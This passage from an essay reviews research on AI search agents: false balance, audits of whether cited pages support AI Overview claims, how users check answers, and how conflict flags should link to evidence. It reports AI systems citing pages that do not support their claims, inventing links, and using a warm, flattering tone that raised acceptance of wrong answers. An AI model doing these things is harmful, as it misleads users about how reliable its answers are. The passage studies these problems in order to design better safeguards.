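False balance means presenting two opposing views as equally well supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Journalists faced this problem long before search agents did.

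Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. Nearly all of the experts agreed on some questions, and they were divided on others. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less difference between the two kinds of question than participants who saw only the counts. An agent that quotes one page for a claim and one against it could therefore mislead users even if it also says that most experts favour one side.

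Explaining what is wrong with the weaker side's case may work better than only stating what most experts think. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked Americans what share of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. People raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points after reading that the share is 97%. Almost all of this gain disappeared when people also read about a petition in which thousands of supposed scientists denied that humans are causing climate change. A general warning about misleading tactics, placed before the petition, preserved about a third of the gain. A longer warning that also explained what was wrong with the petition, including that very few signers had a background in climate science, preserved about two thirds.

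These experiments measured what people thought experts believed. They didn't test whether people made better decisions, and neither involved an AI. But they suggest that an agent should put its reason for discounting a page next to the page's claim, as in "One page disputes this, but it sells a competing product and cites no studies."

The agent also needs to base any statement about expert opinion on better evidence, such as a clinical guideline or a survey of specialists, rather than on a count of the pages it retrieved.

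### When readers should judge a dispute themselves

Showing a disagreement invites users to judge for themselves, which helps only if they judge better than the AI does. Compare someone who always follows the AI with someone who follows it except on disputed answers, where they choose between the sides:

change in accuracy = share of answers in dispute × (reader's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

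The table applies this to four invented cases in which 20% of answers are in dispute.

| AI's accuracy on disputed answers | Reader's accuracy on disputed answers | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | +6 |
| 50% | 55% | +1 |
| 90% | 80% | −2 |
| 90% | 55% | −7 |

In the used-car experiment, disagreement did not predict error. The AI was right on 75% of the listings by design, whether or not they were disputed. People who saw the disagreement were right on about 64% of the disputed listings, so they would have done better to copy the advice. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong every time its explanation was inconsistent, so any error that people caught was a gain.

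Real disagreements between web pages probably fall between these extremes. A developer can find out where they fall by comparing the agent's accuracy on contested and uncontested claims. If accuracy is about the same on both, a bare notice that sources disagree won't help users choose which answers to doubt, although they may still learn something from it that they want to know about the topic.

If disagreement does predict error, the agent should say so. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for the advice's reliability, and explaining why the assessments differ. They didn't test these ideas. A search agent could follow the second suggestion by saying "When pages disagree about a date, my answer is wrong about four times in ten", if its developer had test results to support that figure.

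Explaining why sources conflict can also help users judge more accurately. "Sources give 35, 37 or 38 countries" doesn't show the user which number is current, but adding the date of each page lets almost anyone pick the latest. The fasting dispute is harder because a user can read that one page reports small studies and another advises against fasting, and still not know which applies to them. The agent can narrow the question by asking whether they take insulin, or by showing clinical guidance for people on their medicine. If neither settles it, the most useful addition to the two views is a question the user can take to their doctor.

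## Making sources easy to check and finding out who checks them

To settle a dispute between two web pages, a user usually has to read the relevant part of each. An agent can make this easier by adding links, but a link helps only if the page it leads to contains the evidence. Audits of AI search tools have found that many of their links lead to pages that don't.

### How often a cited page supports the claim

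*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the cited pages whose text the researchers could collect.

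| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a cited page describes a loop around it without entering orbit) |
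| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one cited page gives 2023) |

About one claim in nine therefore lacked clear support. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers didn't collect social media posts or videos, which made up 14% of the citations. If these supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather figures also failed only because the cited page had changed before the researchers copied it.

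The last row is close to a count of contested claims in a real product, and its 1.4% is well below 5%, the lower of the two rates assumed earlier for conflict detectors. If 1.4% of claims were contested, a detector with ConflictScore's error rates on its own benchmark would be right in only about 36% of its flags. The share of contested claims is probably higher for a search agent that reads widely. Xu and colleagues could compare only the pages that Google cited, and more than half of the overviews were about sport or entertainment.

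A second audit found much worse results for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, among other things, but that advice appeared on none of the cited pages.

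In the first audit, by contrast, 94.8% of health claims had support. The questions explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a personal situation. Xu and colleagues also used a looser test. They counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages cited for that statement. An overview cites a median of eight pages, so a claim can pass the looser test even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page. A user who wanted to confirm the claim might have to open all eight.

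Overviews also lacked citations where users might need them most. They cited no source for 17.6% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of those classed as low risk.

A claim that the cited page doesn't support may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. A user can open a link to check whether the agent reported the page faithfully, but needs a second source to check whether the page is right.

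### Which pages the assistants cite

The two audits seem to disagree about the quality of the sources Google cites in its overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria, such as naming a qualified author. Xu and colleagues found that the cited websites were more credible on average than the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible than the first three. A user who would have read only the top few results may therefore not get better sources from an overview.

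Some assistants also cite propaganda. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Among cited websites with a credibility rating, the share rated credible ranged from 71% for GPT-5 to 86% for Perplexity. Only 0.7% to 2.3% had a low rating, and most of the rest were mixed. But because GPT-5 cited about 20 pages per conversation, 15% of its conversations still included at least one disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% without it.

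A link can also lead to a copy of the right article or to a page that doesn't exist. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for each excerpt returned the original in the first three results, but the AI tools invented some links and cited syndicated or copied versions of some articles. A copy may be enough to confirm a quotation, but it can hide where a report came from.

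These two tests used 2025 systems, and current ones may cite better pages.

Google gives a more favourable account, saying it designed AI Overviews to appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Its *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a help page for website owners, covers how the company chooses links, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what owners can do if an answer misattributes their content. Xu and colleagues also quote Google's claim that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". That claim is hard to reconcile with the overviews' most common fault, which is making a claim that no cited page mentions. Xu and colleagues recommend that Google publish measurable performance targets for each topic and support independent audits.

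### What people say and what they do

Most users say they check AI answers at least occasionally. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of them, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the AI how confident it was.

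The 94.7% includes both people who check one answer a month and people who check nine in ten, so the reasons people gave for checking are more informative. The most common was wanting accurate information for themselves (58.5%), followed by wanting to be accurate before sharing the information (52.2%). Only 38.9% said they double-checked because the subject was important or high-stakes.

People open few links when researchers watch them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning references. The rates of pointing at references and clicking on them were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5.

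One student can account for many clicks and another for none, so these rates don't mean that a quarter of the students checked. With only 12 students, the differences between systems could be due to chance. The students had been told to assess accuracy, so people with no such instruction might click less. The students pointed at references more often than they clicked on them, and in seven of the nine systems pointing opened a preview, which takes less effort to read than a page.

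A much larger experiment suggests that AI answers themselves reduce clicking. Xu and colleagues describe a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. Users weren't more satisfied. Because assignment was random, the overviews probably caused the changes in clicking. But users don't always need to check a source. Someone looking up a cinema's opening hours, for example, may have no reason to read further.

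Users also check answers by questioning the AI itself. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 exchanges from conversation logs in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The other users carried on without visible doubt, although some may have looked elsewhere first. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the AI to find its own mistake.

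Many of the answers in these logs sounded better sourced than they were. Biswas and Lin's software detected an appeal to research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. After a rough correction for false matches, answers with such appeals still outnumbered answers with web addresses by about 16 to 1. Users may have seen more links than the logs contain, because the exported conversations didn't always preserve them. Even so, a user has nothing to open when an answer says "according to official guidance", or a flag says "experts disagree", without a link.

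Hedging was only weakly related to what users did next. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence, and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer, rather than carry on. These are correlations, and harder questions may produce both more hedging and more doubt.

### Who checks

Averages hide large differences between people. In a May 2026 paper, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button beside each answer opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. On ordinary web pages, as opposed to other chatbots and AI summaries, the participants split into three groups:

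| Questions for which they opened an ordinary web page | People |
|---|---|
| All six | 82 |
| Between one and five | 54 |
| None | 63 |

Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People were also more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

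Yazan and colleagues attribute the correlation between trust and checking to existing trust, but they measured trust after the task, so people who had just caught the chatbot in several mistakes may have reported less trust. The participants were also probably more motivated than average, since most people who started the survey dropped out when asked to install the extension. Those who stayed consulted another source on more than 60% of questions, far more often than Ouyang and Narechania's students clicked.

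They hardly ever used the links in the answers. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited were pages the chatbot had linked to. The search button may have drawn attention away from the links, but the result suggests that a row of citations may not prompt as much checking as some designers expect.

Yazan and colleagues assigned the chatbot's tone at random, so its effects are easier to interpret. Some people got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but it didn't change how often they checked.

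The researchers emphasize that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, as several of the displays described earlier did. It also didn't significantly reduce the share of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have picked another wrong one.

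An agent's tone could therefore make its flags less effective. If an answer opens enthusiastically and mentions a dispute three sentences later, the opening may encourage the user to accept the answer before reaching the flag. Participants in this experiment saw no flags, so a developer would have to test tone and flags together.

### Passages, full documents and AI explanations

People might check more if checking took less time. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence in an experiment with 162 people in the US. Participants judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and 30% of the facts were wrong. One article reported that feeding predators reduced attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, predator sightings fell by 70%.

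One group could open the full article. Another saw three paragraphs from it, chosen by a standard search formula because they shared the most distinctive words with the AI's answer. The third group saw an explanation written by a language model.

Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted the AI's answers. The formula for final accuracy and a matching one for acceptance then give estimates of *x* and *y*:

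accuracy = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*

acceptance = 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *y*)

Adding the two equations gives accuracy + acceptance = 1.4*x* + 0.3. Solving this gives *x* and then *y*. The table includes the results.

| Evidence | Average time per answer | Accepted right answers (*x*) | Rejected wrong answers (*y*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% | 83.1% |
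| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 41% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw AI explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. In the formula for checking, the passages reduced the effort of a check without reducing the chance that it caught an error, while the explanations reduced both.

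The explanations were probably worse than they needed to be, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. A model asked to look for errors might have done better. But the general pattern has appeared elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues describe work by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims faster with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but did worse when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

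People who saw passages also rejected about 16% of right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain everything they needed. This matters more when the AI is usually right. If *x* and *y* stayed the same, reading passages would be more accurate than copying the AI only when the AI was right less than about 84% of the time. For the full article, the limit would be about 89%. People would probably reject fewer answers from a better AI, so the real limits may be higher. But the calculation gives a reason to put passages beside flagged claims, where errors are more common, instead of beside every sentence.

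When the answer was a single fact, such as where a study took place, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to how accurately people judged it. For complex answers, such as a list or summary of the main threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be chance. An agent should therefore keep a link to the full page next to any passage it shows.

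The experiment doesn't show whether people would open the passages in everyday use. Irons and colleagues excluded data from participants who seemed not to have used the evidence, so the results describe people who had already decided to check.

The eight AI users Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar to the passages: quotations from a source, tied to specific claims, rather than plain links. They also preferred text that unfolds within the answer rather than a window that opens on top of it. One said they would click on a source but probably not check the information if they were in a rush. Others had followed links to websites that didn't exist.

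More detailed evidence can change attitudes without changing behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. The interface lowered people's trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. Doubt alone may not reduce reliance if correcting the answer still takes a lot of work. A display can also reduce checking by looking complete, as the diagrams of step-by-step uncertainty seemed to do in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

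### Whether checking helps

Checking helps when it leads people to good evidence they can understand. The mostly accurate links in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment did this, as did the second queries in the shopping experiment.

Searching the web without such help can mislead people. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), described by Yazan and colleagues, searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results. Someone who looks up a false story may find mainly websites that repeat it, particularly if they search for its exact wording.

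"Search the web to verify this" is weak advice for the claims an agent is most likely to flag, because a contested claim has, by definition, at least one page supporting each side. False news stories pose a similar problem, since they often have their own networks of supporting pages. Checking a typical AI answer is different, because a model's misreading of a page may have no supporting pages.

Most of Yazan and colleagues' questions were hard because sources conflicted or only partly matched the question, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, researchers reported in 2001 that bottlenose dolphins could recognize themselves in a mirror. A 2006 study found the same in Asian elephants and became better known, so many pages name elephants as the first non-primates to do it. A person who searches for the answer can easily find several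 pages with the same wrong answer.

On these questions, the number of other AI sources people consulted, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, predicted their accuracy, but the number of ordinary web pages they opened didn't. Yazan and colleagues suggest that using other AI tools to verify answers could be a good strategy, but their evidence is weak because people chose for themselves whether to use a second AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

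The researchers' own analysis suggests the same. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but when a person consulted more than usual on a particular question, they were no more likely than usual to get it right. If the second AI had supplied the missing answer, accuracy should have risen on those questions.

Consulting more AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right, but the association was not significant when it was wrong, which is when people needed help. In written comments, participants most often cited agreement between sources as their reason for choosing an answer. However, two AI systems may find the same misleading pages, and their agreement can then look like independent confirmation.

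People can also do well with less checking if the AI is reliable. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people used either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites and did no worse. Counting opened links is therefore a poor way to judge a flag. A better measure is whether people check the claims that need checking and find evidence that settles them.

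### What a flag should link to

A flag can spare users an open-ended search by pointing them directly to the disagreement. Here is an invented example using the question about mirrors.

| Part of the flag | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Contested sentence | "Bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates known to recognize themselves in a mirror." |
| Passage that supports it | The sentence in the dolphin study that reports the result |
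| Passage that contradicts it | A sentence from a news page that says elephants were first |
| Dates | Dolphin study: 2001. Elephant study: 2006. |
| Origins | The dolphin passage comes from the study itself. The news page and two others all rely on the elephant study. |
| Reason for the answer | The dolphin study came out five years earlier. |

A reader could settle this dispute in a few seconds. If they had only the names of four websites, they would have to open several pages and might conclude that three sources outweigh one.

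The flag should mark a single sentence because a link at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which claim it supports. Agnoli and colleagues' audit suggests that even links attached to particular statements often lead to pages that don't support them. Before showing a quotation, the agent's software can search the cited page for the exact words. This takes little computation and catches invented quotations, but it can't detect a real quotation taken out of context.

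The agent also needs to search for the two passages separately. Irons and colleagues' system searched for paragraphs that resembled the AI's answer, which finds supporting text well but may miss a contradiction that uses different words. A second search based on the opposing claim would help, as with web searches.

Each passage should include enough of the surrounding text to show whom it applies to. The third fasting passage covers only type 2 diabetes, and a quotation that left this out would mislead someone with type 1. A link to the full page can take the user straight to the quoted passage. Google already includes a snippet of the relevant text in many of its citation links, which lets a browser scroll to that text and highlight it.

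A date helps only if users can tell what it refers to. A page updated last week may report a study from 2006, so the flag should give the dates of both the page and its evidence if they differ. The flag should also group pages that share an origin. If the agent can't trace a page's origin, it should say so.

Agents should show the most important passage without requiring a click, since few people open links. Suppose 100 users read a wrong claim, and 80% of those who see the opposing passage notice the error. If the passage is behind a link that 12 users open, about 10 notice the error. If it appears below the claim and 50 read it, 40 notice the error. The numbers of readers are invented, except for the 12% click rate, which is close to ChatGPT's in Ouyang and Narechania's study. A visible passage would also reach people who trust chatbots and rarely check, as long as they read the answer.

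An agent can't show passages from sources for every claim without making its answers very long. It could show them automatically for serious disputes, show them on request for lesser ones, and give only an ordinary link for undisputed claims.

Developers can then compare how often users open the evidence for flagged and unflagged claims. The flag is directing users' attention if they open the evidence for 20% of flagged claims and 5% of the others, but not if they open it for 10% of each. These logs leave out people who search elsewhere, as most of Yazan and colleagues' participants did, and include people who open a page and close it unread. To find out whether the evidence helped, a developer still has to give users some answers known to be wrong and count how many they catch.
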